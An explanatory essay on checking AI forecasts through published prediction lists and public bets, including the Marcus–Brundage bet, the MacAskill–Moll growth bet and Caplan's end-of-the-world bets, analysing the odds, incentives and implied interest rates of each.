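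Their last prediction is meant to let survivors check a claim about catastrophe. They gave an 80% chance that by 2060 historians will agree that humanity faced more than a 33% risk of a catastrophe between 2025 and 2055 that would kill over 95% of people. This can come true even if no catastrophe happens. But historians may find it as hard to agree on that probability as people do now, and a forecaster who is wrong won't find out for 34 years.

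Ren and Khoja acknowledged that their questions are closely related and that many of the forecasts could therefore fail together. They invited anyone who disagreed to publish a competing list.

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) discusses ten forecasts that its author published in January 2026. Five covered tasks that AI had an 80% chance of accomplishing by the end of the year, and five covered harder tasks with a 20% chance. By August, AI had beaten a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but hadn't organized a wedding. The author judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected.

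One of the harder tasks was writing a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper themselves. The author called the result ambiguous and said the forecast had been beaten "in spirit". Brooks was inclined to say that the promised technology hadn't arrived, because robotaxis need occasional human help. Each interpreted a doubtful case to suit their general view of AI, though the author's verdict on the mathematics task went against their own 20% forecast.

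Outsiders can score the lists instead. Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* collected predictions by dozens of people and found that most of those about 2025 had overestimated AI. Taylor's own prediction was one of the exceptions. Taylor warned that the sample, like other collections of notable predictions, over-represents people who expect impressive results.

### Betting on what AI will do

A bet gives each forecaster an opponent who wants clear terms and has a reason to check the result. Gary Marcus made one on 30 December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book, and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus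 gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

If only the money mattered, Brundage would need to be at least 91% sure of winning, since he risks ten times what he stands to gain. In an early 2025 snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance. But both men pledged to donate the same amounts even if they win, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The odds may be better evidence of how confident Brundage was willing to look than of what he was willing to lose. They are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, since he would have found these terms attractive even if he thought AI had an 80% chance of succeeding. According to the announcement, readers should not infer his beliefs from the odds.

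The choice of tasks matters as much as the odds. Four of them need the abilities of the very best humans, and AI must do at least two of these to reach eight. An Astral Codex Ten post reproduced in *Miles Brundage* objected that Brundage had given Marcus terms that were too favorable. AI could make a Nobel-quality discovery but fall just short of writing a Pulitzer-quality book, and Marcus could then claim victory over the optimists. The two men also had to relax the task of translating mathematical proofs into computer-checkable form after a mathematician raised concerns about it. A panel of judges will settle whatever remains unclear.

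At the end of 2025, Taylor thought AI could perhaps do the reading task, but not four of the ten tasks. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, agreed that no system had solved more than four, and perhaps none had solved any. Both made these assessments before AI agents began solving open mathematical problems in large numbers in 2026. That progress is relevant to at least the proof task and perhaps the scientific discovery task. Brundage still has until the end of 2027.

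In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill and two others made a larger bet that US output per person, adjusted for inflation, will rise at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at some point before the end of 2033. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), they staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The terms exclude a rebound from a recession and count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

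At those odds, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, and Moll's side profits if it is below. The bet therefore shows whether each person's estimate is above or below 20%, but not by how much. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* avoids this problem by giving both bettors' estimates of the chance of a crash, which were about 25% and about 4%. Both would have expected to profit at any odds between those figures.

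The size of a bet can be a misleading measure of confidence because it also depends on the bettor's wealth. Ho staked $200,000 and Moll $40,000, but Ho wasn't necessarily five times as confident. A doctoral student who was more confident than either could not have afforded to bet that much. The winnings may also be worth less to the winners. If explosive growth made everyone so rich that a dollar mattered half as much, MacAskill's side would need a chance of winning above 33%, rather than 20%, to come out ahead on average.

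None of the growth bettors has set money aside. The terms call the bet an honour commitment "backed by reputation", so the parties rely on fear of public disgrace to make one another pay. Someone who already worries about looking foolish will find a bet less attractive than an ordinary forecast, because a bet has a named loser and gives an opponent a reason to announce the result.

### Paying the pessimist first

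Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so when the economist Bryan Caplan bet against it with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017, he paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately. According to Caplan's *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that humans don't control hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on that date.

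Yudkowsky has in effect taken a loan that he must repay only if humanity survives. Suppose he values $100 in 2017 as much as $129 in 2030, which is what it would become at 2% a year above inflation. The bet is worth taking if $200 times the chance of survival is less than $129, so he needs to put the chance of extinction above about 35%. But a bank couldn't collect after extinction either, so if one would lend to him at that rate, he would do better to borrow there, however certain he was of extinction.

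For Caplan, the bet is an investment that pays about 5.5% a year above inflation. He described it as primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level, and said he would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, so his side of the bet reveals little about AI in particular. Only Yudkowsky can be publicly proved wrong, because if he is right, nobody will be left to record Caplan's loss. Yudkowsky required Caplan's announcement to mention that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed, perhaps so that nobody would think he was hoping to win.

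*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) reports a second bet on the same terms, with Greg Colbourn, who received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, in 2030. Because less than four years remained, Colbourn is paying a real interest rate of more than 19% a year. Caplan added that people who truly believed in AI doom would borrow heavily to enjoy their last years, and that he had never met anyone who claimed to be doing so.

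That objection would be strong if borrowing were easy and the believers were nearly certain. Colbourn also has a €10,000 bet that runs to the end of 2027. In the comments on *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, one participant reported being able to borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10% interest and with the risk of losing the collateral. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 25% has, by her own estimate, a 75% chance of having to repay what she borrows. And a person who thinks she can still help prevent the disaster may prefer to keep her savings and credit for that.
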